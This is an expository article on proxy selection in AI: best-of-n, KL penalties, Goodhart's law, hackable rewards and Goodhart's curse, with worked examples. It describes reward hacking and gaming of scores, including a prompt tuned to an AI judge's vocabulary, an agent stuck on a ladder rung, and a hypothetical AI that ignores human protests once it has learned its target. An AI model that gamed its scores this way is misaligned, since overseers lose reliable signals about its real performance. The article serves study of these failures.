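# Proxy and True Utility in AI Selection: When the Highest-Scoring Candidate Is Not the Best One

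## Candidates, a score and a real objective

Proxy selection means choosing among options by a score that a machine can compute instead of by the real objective. Much of modern AI depends on it. A chatbot may draft sixteen replies and return the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, and a company may train several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark result. The score stands in for something like helpfulness or correctness, which is hard to measure and sometimes impossible to write down. The practice works as long as high-scoring options also meet the real objective well, and it fails when the highest-scoring option is a poor one.

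A candidate is any option the system can select, such as an answer, a design, a trained model, or a policy (a rule for what an agent does in each situation). Each candidate has a true utility, U, which is how good it is by the designers' real objective, and a proxy utility, Û, which is the score the system computes. The system selects the argmax of Û, the candidate (or set of tied candidates) with the highest score. The proxy error is e = Û − U.

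U is an idealisation, and a sceptic may doubt that value can be expressed in numbers, but the model assumes less than it seems to. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of proxy failure, that U need not be unique, since multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant gives an equally good version. The proxy error, Û minus U, requires more, because the subtraction makes sense only if both are on a common scale. Even then, a large error is harmless if it is the same for every candidate, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

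### Regret and loss against the baseline

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs of a language model. The letters below differ from those in the original. The second column is the base distribution, which is how often the model produces each output before any selection using Û.

| Candidate | Base probability | U | Û | e = Û − U |
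|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

The proxy is nearly right for the three common outputs, but its argmax is E, a rare output with a true utility of 0.10. Regret is the true utility of the best available candidate minus that of the selected one, here 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Loss against the baseline is the average true utility of a random draw from the base distribution minus that of the selected candidate, here 0.3085 − 0.10 = 0.2085. The designers would therefore have done better, on average, to ignore the score and draw at random.

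Regret and loss against the baseline can differ in sign. If the model never produces E, the argmax is D, with a true utility of 0.40. Regret is still 0.50 because C was available, but D beats a random draw by about 0.09, so the loss against that baseline is negative. The loss also depends on which baseline is used. If the status quo is to return A every time, even E is an improvement of 0.10.

Neth draws the same distinction, under the names "ideal" and "actual" proxy loss, and gives an example with a continuum of candidates. The world has two valuable features, x and y (happiness and beauty, say), both nonnegative, and U = x + y. Resources limit the options to points where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. U is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where U is about 4.25, so regret is about 2.4. Whether this is worse than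 doing nothing depends on the starting point. From (2, 2), U rises by about 0.25, while from (3, 3) it falls by about 1.75.

Regret is never negative, and it is never smaller than the loss against the baseline, because the best available candidate is at least as good as the status quo. Neth observes that regret is the most it would be worth giving up to find and maximise U itself. The loss against the baseline shows whether using the proxy was better than leaving things alone.

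### What AI systems select

The most direct case is choosing one answer from several samples from the same model. The score often comes from a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to rate outputs. For code it may come from unit tests, and for mathematics from a program that checks the final answer.

Training is also a form of selection, though a less visible one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted reward. The candidates are whole policies, and the optimiser searches among them step by step without listing them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and variants that replace the human judges with an AI judge or automatic checkers. Each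 variant has its own proxy. For instance, a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation.

Developers also select among finished models, using a benchmark score as Û, and among prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automatic search over prompts found a revision that raised an AI judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change.

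### How a proxy departs from the objective

Neth separates three ways in which Û can differ from U.

A proxy can omit features that matter. Step count measures only one part of health, and a test suite can check that a program returns the right outputs without measuring how much memory it uses. Neth calls such a measure a "subset proxy". The formal model in *Against Proxy Optimization* mainly concerns subset proxies, because limits on measurement make them so common.

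A proxy can also include the right features but combine them too simply. Designers who know that x and y both matter, but not how much each matters, may just add them. If the true utility is 3x + y, a candidate with x = 2 and y = 1 is worth 7, and one with x = 0 and y = 4 is worth 4. Their proxy scores are 3 and 4, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate means choosing the worse one.

A proxy can also measure something that isn't part of the objective but tends to accompany it. Good research tends to attract citations, for example, but citations don't make it good. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in reward models, which can learn to reward an authoritative tone or tidy formatting because human raters often approved of answers that had them. A language model can produce the tone without the substance. The vocabulary in Wahi's prompt example played the same role.

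### Best-of-n and selection pressure

Best-of-n is the simplest of the common procedures, and much of the theory concerns it. The system draws n candidates at random from a generator, computes Û for each and returns the candidate with the highest score. The number n sets the selection pressure, or how strongly the procedure favours high Û. With n = 1 there is no selection, and as n grows the result approaches the argmax over everything the generator can produce. Other procedures set the pressure differently. For example, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models it as a threshold, where only states whose metric reaches some level c are permissible and a higher c means more pressure.

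For the five candidates above, the effect of n follows exactly. Best-of-n returns C when all n draws score no higher than C and at least one of them is C. Since A, B and C together have probability 0.96, and A and B together 0.80, the chance is 0.96^n − 0.80^n. The same reasoning for the other candidates gives these averages:

| n | Average Û | Average U | Loss against a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
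| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | −0.371 |
| 16 | 0.854 | 0.626 | −0.317 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | −0.046 |
| 256 | 0.978 | 0.183 | +0.125 |

The average score keeps rising as n increases. True utility more than doubles, peaking at n = 8, and then falls as the rare outputs D and E begin to appear among the draws and are selected. By n = 256 the selected output is worse, on average, than a random one. Looking only at a full argmax would miss the gains at intermediate n.

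Average true utility can also fall from the start. Wahi also scores the five outputs with a proxy whose largest error is on A, the most common and worst output. Under that proxy, even best-of-2 lowers the average true utility from 0.309 to about 0.179, and more draws lower it further.

### Measuring pressure by KL divergence

A sample count describes best-of-n well enough, but reinforcement learning has no n. To put different methods on one axis, researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p is the base distribution and q the distribution after selection, then

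KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. It is zero when q and p are identical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this measure to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, and found that reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence both to improve the outcome and to make it worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also measures optimisation effort as a KL budget.

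For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. To derive this, we can place a very large number of candidates with distinct scores at their quantiles u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that about half of the selections at n = 64 come from the top one percent. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, this gives the formula above. At n = 16 the result is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84.

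Several earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence for any generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the five-candidate example, the exact divergence at n = 16 is 1.68. The formula is close to exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is plausible for long passages of text but false for short answers.

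Training methods often penalise the same quantity, the KL divergence from the original model. They maximise the average Û minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. The ideal solution multiplies each base probability by exp(Û/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Wahi applied this formula to the five outputs as a stand-in for training, without modelling how a real network learns. As β decreased, true utility rose to about 0.666 and then fell to 0.398 at the smallest β tested, much as it did under best-of-n.

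But a small divergence does not guarantee a small error, because KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution, not whether it has moved towards outputs the proxy scores wrongly. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, of which only the second has a proxy error, equal to 1. Changing the probabilities to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) gives a divergence of 0.280 and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) gives a divergence of 0.013 but raises the average error from 0.33 to 0.40.

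### Goodhart's law and three views

The saying most often attached to this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account in Goodhart's voice, reposted by an unsigned blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on only limited observation. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the later, more familiar wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern,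 who wrote in 1997 about examination performance: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

As a saying, Goodhart's law does not specify how much optimisation pressure makes a measure fail or how bad the result will be. Researchers hold three main views on this. The first is that maximising a fixed, imperfect proxy eventually does harm, which Neth defends under stated conditions. The second is that the outcome depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be, so more selection keeps helping under some distributions of error and stops helping under others. The third is that the outcome depends on how the proxy ranks the top candidates at the pressure the system actually uses.

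## When a different ranking changes the choice

Most proxy errors don't change the choice, because they don't put the wrong candidate on top. In Wahi's five-output example, the proxy scores B and C slightly too low, but on a list of only A, B and C, the best candidate, C, still has the highest proxy score. The exact condition for an error to change the choice depends on whether the system chooses from one list or many, and on whether the candidates are definite outcomes or gambles.

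### One list and every list

In a finite list of candidates, several may tie for the highest Û, and the system then has to break the tie. Regret is zero however the tie is broken if and only if every maximiser of Û also maximises U. If some maximiser a of Û does not maximise U, a tie-break that picks a leaves a positive regret of max U − U(a).

This fixed-list condition is only about the top. Further down, Û can order the candidates in any way at all without affecting the choice.

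But few systems face a single list. Best-of-n draws new candidates for every prompt, and developers keep adding models and designs to the ones they already have. For regret to be zero on every possible sub-list, under any tie-break, the proxy has to meet a stronger condition:

Û(a) ≥ Û(b) implies U(a) ≥ U(b), for all candidates a and b.

Suppose that, for every pair of candidates, Û(a) ≥ Û(b) implies U(a) ≥ U(b). If a maximises Û on some sub-list, then Û(a) ≥ Û(b) for every b on that sub-list, so U(a) ≥ U(b) for every such b, and a is truly best. Now suppose the condition fails, so that Û(a) ≥ Û(b) but U(a) < U(b) for some pair. Then a maximises Û on the two-element list {a, b}, and selecting it gives U(b) − U(a) less true utility than selecting b.

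The every-list condition excludes all misrankings, which are pairs that Û and U rank in opposite orders. It also excludes pairs that tie on Û but differ in U, because a tie-break could select the worse candidate. Û may, however, give different scores to two candidates with the same true utility, since it doesn't matter which of them is chosen.

Wahi's proxy fails this condition, misranking five of the ten pairs of outputs. Each misranked pair includes D or E, so the proxy correctly ranks any list that contains neither. At n = 16, about 52% of best-of-n draws are such lists.

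Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true preference ordering, a definition close to the every-list condition. This is broad enough to include a reward model that ranks two mediocre answers in the wrong order, even if neither answer ever reaches the top of a list.

### When good enough will do

Designers often need an acceptable candidate, not the best one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives a test for this case. The designer first identifies the set of candidates that meet the stated human and safety requirements, then checks whether any candidate with the highest proxy score lies outside that set.

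Suppose an output is acceptable if its true utility is at least 0.40. If Wahi's model never produces E, D has the highest proxy score and is barely acceptable, although its regret is 0.50. If the model can produce E, E has the highest proxy score but is unacceptable.

The acceptable-set test is weaker than the fixed-list condition as long as all the truly best candidates are acceptable. They may not be if U leaves out a hard safety constraint, because the candidate with the highest U may violate it. A choice with zero regret can then be unacceptable. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a failed test reveals a possible defect in the criterion but does not predict what a deployed system will do, because tie-breaking, restricted permissions or another safeguard may still keep the unacceptable candidate from acting.

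### Why overall agreement is not enough

People often check a proxy by how well it agrees with U overall. Three popular measures are pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs that the proxy and U put in the same order), Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) and Spearman's rho (the correlation between the two sets of ranks). A proxy can score almost perfectly on all three and still rank the worst candidate first.

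Take 1,000 candidates with distinct true utilities, and a proxy that ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The proxy misranks the 999 that include the misplaced candidate, so pairwise accuracy is 1 − 999/499,500, or 99.8%, and tau is 0.998 − 0.002 = 0.996. For Spearman's rho, the misplaced candidate moves by 999 ranks and each of the others by one. The squared differences add up to 999² + 999 = 999,000, and the standard formula gives

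rho = 1 − 6 × 999,000 / (1,000 × (1,000² − 1)) ≈ 0.994.

With N candidates, pairwise accuracy is 1 − 2/N, tau is 1 − 4/N and rho is 1 − 6/(N + 1). All three approach 1 as N grows, but the candidate with the highest proxy score is still the worst one.

Poor overall agreement is no proof of a bad choice either. A proxy that puts the best candidate first and the other 999 in reverse order has the opposite scores:

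| Proxy | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Argmax of Û |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, but with the worst candidate first | 99.8% | 0.996 | 0.994 | The worst |
| Reversed, but with the best candidate first | 0.2% | −0.996 | −0.994 | The best |

All three measures depend on the order of the whole list, while the argmax depends only on which candidate comes first. The effect of the misplaced candidate therefore depends on how often it is among the candidates being compared. A system that draws 16 of the 1,000 at random includes it about 1.6% of the time, and otherwise picks the best of its 16. This is one reason to measure agreement near the top separately, as the rank response curve does by showing the average U at each quantile of Û.

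*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no bound on expected regret in terms of pairwise error holds for all problems, even if the bound also uses a measure of divergence between distributions. It also shows that pairwise error and squared error are generally incomparable. For example, a proxy equal to 10 times the true utility U ranks every pair correctly, but its squared error can be arbitrarily large.

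*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar result for a real judge, a language model that scored candidate answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over the whole dataset. But when it picked one of four answers to each prompt, it captured only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved.

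Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can reach a respectable correlation by detecting which prompts tend to get better answers, even if it can't tell apart four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The scores were also coarse, with ties in 67% of pairwise comparisons, so the tie-break often mattered. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg had the judge compare the answers directly instead of scoring each one alone, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

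Picking the best candidate is also harder when the list is longer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests AI judges on the recorded work of research agents, which are systems that gather and use evidence over many steps. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified record from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when they scored it against a single flawed one. To illustrate how steep such a drop can be, suppose the verified record always gets the same score, and each flawed record independently has a 10% chance of beating it. The judge is then right 90% of the time against one flawed record, but only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time against seven.

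### What a limit on the error guarantees

A limit on the size of the error does give a guarantee, provided that it holds for every candidate. Suppose that U and Û are on a common scale and that |e| is at most ε everywhere. Let a be the selected candidate and b a truly best one. Then

U(b) ≤ Û(b) + ε ≤ Û(a) + ε ≤ U(a) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that a has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. Sienicki and Sienicki prove this for policies, and *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same proof for a list of candidates. The factor of two is necessary because, if the proxy scores a bad candidate ε too high and a good one ε too low, the two can receive equal scores even though their true utilities differ by 2ε.

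If every score is within ε of the true utility and a scores more than 2ε above every other candidate c, then a is truly best, because U(a) ≥ Û(a) − ε > Û(c) + ε ≥ U(c). With a smaller lead L over the runner-up, the regret from choosing a is at most 2ε − L. Suppose the top two scores are 0.80 and 0.70. If no error exceeds 0.04, the winner is certainly the best, because its lead of 0.10 is more than 0.08. If errors can reach 0.06, another candidate may be better, but by no more than 0.02.

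The regret bound of 2ε requires the error to be at most ε on every output, not just on average. In Wahi's example, the average absolute error under the base distribution is only about 0.054, and 96% of draws have an error of 0.10 or less. Using 0.054 as ε would give a bound of about 0.11. The actual regret is 0.80, because the argmax is an output with an error of 0.90 that turns up once in 200 draws. With the correct ε of 0.90, the bound is 1.80, which is uninformative because it is twice the range of U. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that an error can be small on tested examples and much larger on the policies that optimisation reaches. They add that the guarantee covers only what U measures, so low regret in U does not establish safety if U omits a critical constraint.

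The choice of quantity used as U also matters. In the training method that Zhong and colleagues propose, a language-model agent receives a short written hint, or "skill", only if the hint's utility, estimated from a few recorded attempts at the task, is positive. The utility being estimated is also a proxy. It measures how much the hint raises the probability the model gives to successful attempts and lowers the probability it gives to failed ones. The 2ε bound therefore limits regret in that proxy, but does not by itself guarantee anything about success on the task.

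To connect the two, the paper has to assume that the real gain from a hint is at least k times the proxy, minus a constant c, where k is positive. Under that assumption, the real gain is never negative if the system uses a hint only when the hint's estimated utility exceeds a threshold of at least ε + c/k. The experiments use a threshold of zero, which meets that requirement only if ε and c are both zero, so this theorem doesn't explain why the method may work well in practice.

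### When candidates are gambles

So far, each candidate has been a definite option, but many AI systems choose between gambles. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so training it means choosing one distribution over another. Even if the proxy ranks the individual answers in the same order as the true utility, it may still give a higher expected score to a worse distribution.

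Suppose three outcomes have true utility U = 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy Û scores them 0, 0.4 and 1. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so the proxy picks the best outcome from any list of them. Now add a gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes. Its average U and average Û are both 0.5, which is below the middle outcome's U of 0.6 but above its Û of 0.4. The system therefore takes the gamble, with a regret of 0.1. The same reversal happens whenever the gamble's chance of the best outcome is between 40% and 60%.

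U and Û rank all gambles the same way only if Û is a positive affine transformation of U, meaning Û = kU + m for some constants k > 0 and m. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites this as a well-known fact. To see why, we can rescale both functions so that the worst outcome has value 0 and the best has value 1. The value of any other outcome is then the probability p for which that outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If U and Û rank all gambles the same way, they give the same p for every outcome, so the rescaled functions are identical.

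*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) presents a method for writing scoring rubrics that match a user's preferences. It calls a proxy "functionally aligned" if the proxy ranks the possible outputs in the same order as U, and states that optimising such a proxy gives the same optimal policy as optimising U. This is true if the system can return any single output with certainty, but it can be false if the available policies are random. With the three outcomes above, the proxy is functionally aligned, but a policy that always returns the middle output loses to one that returns the best output half the time and the worst the other half.

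The 2ε bound still holds for gambles. A gamble's error is the average of the errors of its outcomes, so if no outcome has an error above ε, no gamble does either. In the example, ε is 0.2, and the regret of 0.1 is below the bound of 0.4.

### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can be safe no matter which policies an optimiser finds. They studied reinforcement learning in an environment with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy's true utility U(π) is its expected total true reward, with later rewards discounted, and Û(π) is the same total computed with the proxy reward.

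A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

Û(π) < Û(π′) and U(π) > U(π′).

The pair is hackable if the set contains at least one misranking, and unhackable otherwise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this definition to language models, with U and Û as average rewards over prompts and sampled responses.

Unhackability is weaker than the every-list condition because it ignores ties. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable with respect to any true reward, but it can't be used to choose between policies. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected return, and they call two rewards equivalent if they put the policies in the same order. A pair is obviously unhackable if one of the rewards is trivial or the two are equivalent. This leaves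 open whether any other pairs are unhackable.

If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then at least one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one is constant, but the theorem also includes equivalence. The result holds in any environment of this kind, whatever its transition probabilities.

The proof is easiest for policies that can remember the past, and it closely follows the argument about gambles. Let the two rewards be unhackable and non-trivial. Some policy must then maximise both, because otherwise a maximiser of U and a maximiser of Û would form a misranked pair. Likewise, some policy minimises both. Let π_λ be the policy that tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst one otherwise. Any policy π has the same U as π_α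 for exactly one α, and the same Û as π_β for exactly one β. If α were smaller than β, any π_λ with λ between them would be misranked against π, with a higher U but a lower Û. The case α > β works the same way. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards give policies the same order.

This argument doesn't work for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In a hallway where an agent can go left or right, for example, a stationary policy can toss a coin at every step, but it can't toss a coin once and then keep walking in the chosen direction. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument for these policies instead. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times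 the visit count, so U and Û are both linear functions of the same visit counts.

U and Û are linear in the visit counts, so their contours are flat, and one contour of each passes through every point in the space of visit counts. If the two contours through a point differ, they cross there, and U is higher and Û is lower in one of the wedges between them. If the set of policies has some volume around that point, it includes a policy inside this wedge, which forms a misranked pair with the policy at the point. U and Û can therefore be unhackable only if their contours are identical. They must also increase in the same direction, since they would otherwise be hackable, so the two rewards are equivalent.

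The argument needs only a set of policies with some volume (an open subset, in the paper's terms), so sensible restrictions on the policies don't avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the maximum has volume, however small the margin. The same theorem therefore applies even if we consider only these policies because a competent learner would not stop at a bad one. They also prove that the set of nearly deterministic policies has volume, however close to deterministic the policies are, so the theorem applies there too.

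### Finite sets and simplified rewards

The result changes for finite sets of policies, which have no volume, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Suppose a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It has eight such policies, one for each combination of rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can hide a difference between two policies but can't reverse their order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic, worth 1, above cleaning just the other two rooms, worth 2.

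Even the unhackable proxy in this example can lead to regret. Cleaning all three rooms and cleaning only the attic and bedroom both score 2, so a robot that breaks the tie in favour of less work never cleans the kitchen.

A proxy can also ignore differences in importance, but whether this is safe can depend on a modest change in the values it leaves out. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. Raising the last room's value from 2 to 3 makes the same proxy hackable, because that room is then worth more than the other two together (2.5).

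The paper's general theorem for finite sets of policies is that for any reward function there is another that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to the first and not equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. The order of the policies must change somewhere on this path. Because expected returns change continuously, two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first change does not reverse the order of any pair.

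As originally published, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The original condition is not enough when the set contains only two policies and U gives them different values. A non-trivial proxy must also give them different values, so it either ranks them as U does and is equivalent to U, or reverses the ranking and is hackable.

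Skalse and colleagues give special attention to simplifications, proxies that turn some differences in U into ties but never create or reverse a difference. No simplification meets the every-list condition, because by definition it ties at least one pair of policies that differ in U. On a list of those two policies, an unlucky tie-break returns the worse one. A refinement keeps every difference in U and may add differences between policies of equal true utility. Refinements and equivalent rewards are exactly the proxies that meet the every-list condition. So a designer who wants to be safe on every list has to keep every difference in U, although dropping one may do no harm on a particular list.

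If U gives every policy in a finite set a different value and the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, U has a non-trivial simplification. If U contains ties, it may not have one. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these orders. Skalse and colleagues found that, for these 12, a reward can set two of the policies equal, but setting three equal always makes all four equal. A reward that already ties two of the policies therefore can't be non-trivially simplified any further.

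### A slight tilt and a different corner

The theorem about stochastic policies shows that misranked pairs exist, but not that the policy with the highest Û is a bad one. In the space of visit counts, the possible policies fill a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners are deterministic policies, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner. Replacing U with Û tilts the direction of ascent. A small tilt usually leaves the same corner highest, but a tilt past a certain angle moves the maximum to another corner, which may be far away.

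Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. The measure of success is the average reward per step.

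Let the chance of leaving the common state be 1/15 and the goal be worth 20. An agent that always moves on spends 15/17 of its time in the common state and 1/17 in each of the others, for an average reward of (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12. An agent that stops at the intermediate state gets −1 forever, the lowest average possible. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it assigns the intermediate state a reward of x, as if that state were valuable in itself. Under the proxy, stopping there earns x per step and moving on earns (x + 20)/17, so stopping earns more when x exceeds 1.25. At x = 1.2, the agent that maximises the proxy still always moves on, which is the best behaviour under the true reward. At x = 1.3, it stops at the intermediate state, and its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1.

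At x = 1.2 the proxy is already hackable. It ranks stopping at the intermediate state (1.2) above idling in the common state (0), while their true values are −1 and 0. But this misranking causes no regret if the agent finds the proxy's optimum.

The agent can visit the goal so rarely that no policy averages more than 1.12. An error of 2.3 in a state where the agent can stay forever is therefore large, even though x is small next to the goal's reward of 20. The result is consistent with the 2ε bound, which applies to the errors of whole policies.

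Marklund and colleagues argue that reward learning tends to produce this kind of error because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next as well as what they value in itself. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that a chess player cares about protecting the queen only as a means to winning. If an agent learns rewards from a person's choices and assumes that each choice reflects only the value of the present state, it assigns rewards to useful steps themselves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on learned rewards climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

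### Is the standard too strict?

An unhackable proxy can't misrank any pair of policies in the set, however small the error and however unlikely training is to reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is "arguably too strict". A policy with a low score and a high true utility usually does no harm, because an optimiser that follows the score won't find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so designers needn't worry that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. Simple policies with low scores and high true utility are an exception, because they may appear early in training. They can lead designers to trust the proxy before true utility falls as the score rises further.

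A misranking can be too small to matter. If a proxy's error is at most ε for every policy, the two policies in a misranked pair can differ in U by at most 2ε. When ε is tiny, the pair of rewards will usually still be hackable on the set of all stochastic policies, but the possible loss in U is negligible. The theorem does not distinguish such a proxy from a disastrous one. The paper suggests counting a misranking only if the two policies differ in U by more than some margin.

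One argument for strictness is that nobody can predict well which policies an optimiser will find. The paper mentions a simulated running robot that, after better tuning of its training, discovered a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. Under an unhackable proxy, a sudden jump like this could raise the score but could not lower true utility. No weaker guarantee covers every path an optimiser might take. But on large policy sets, only proxies that are useless or already equivalent to the true reward provide this guarantee.

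The definition of unhackability is more useful when applied to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the definition "particularly strict", applies it to only two, the policy that maximises the current proxy and a reference policy. If the optimised policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy, unhackability then means only that its true utility is no lower. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed another definition, based on a proxy's correlation with the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents in that setting.

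Skalse and colleagues conclude from their results that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and so designers cannot safely optimise them. The first claim is hard to dispute for stochastic policies, since a learned reward would have to match the true ordering exactly to be unhackable. But the theorem alone does not establish that optimising a learned reward is unsafe. The paper itself acknowledges that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and it cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Whether hacking happens depends on which policies the optimiser reaches and how much worse they are, and the definition of a hackable pair includes neither factor.

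## The view that a fixed imperfect proxy eventually does harm

Skalse and colleagues showed that almost any proxy misranks some pair of policies, but they did not show which policy an optimiser ends up with. People who hold the view in this section accept that a sensible proxy can help for a while, but argue that if the proxy stays the same while optimisation continues, the selected candidate eventually becomes bad by the designers' own standard.

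### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the phrase "Goodhart's Curse" for one version of the argument. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that a candidate can have a very high Û because its U is high or because its proxy error is large and positive. An agent that searches hard for high Û therefore tends to find candidates with large positive errors, even if the proxy is right on average. The agent needn't be looking for loopholes, because very high scores are more common where the score is wrong. The idea borrows from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be an overestimate. A more powerful agent searches more widely, so it is more likely to find an error that never mattered before.

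According to the entry, the problem remains even if the AI treats its utility function as an estimate of what people value and improves the estimate as it learns, because the AI can only estimate some formal target that its designers have written down. Learning improves the estimate of that target but doesn't bring the target closer to what people value.

Suppose designers give an AI the target of satisfying human values, which they define by a rule about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about the target and acts cautiously. Later it learns exactly what satisfies the rule, which turns out to be feeding people heroin. By then it has nothing more to learn about the target from their protests. The target was wrong from the start, but at first the AI was too uncertain to act on the error.

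Yudkowsky had made a related argument in an earlier essay, *Value is Fragile*. According to the forum post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, he imagined designers who forget to tell a powerful AI about one dimension of human value, such as consciousness or boredom, and end up with a meaningless or endlessly repetitive future.

These are illustrations, and Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for the curse. The claim also can't hold for every imperfect proxy. In a counterexample that Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant, U and Û follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, so picking the highest Û is still the best strategy and will probably yield a high U.

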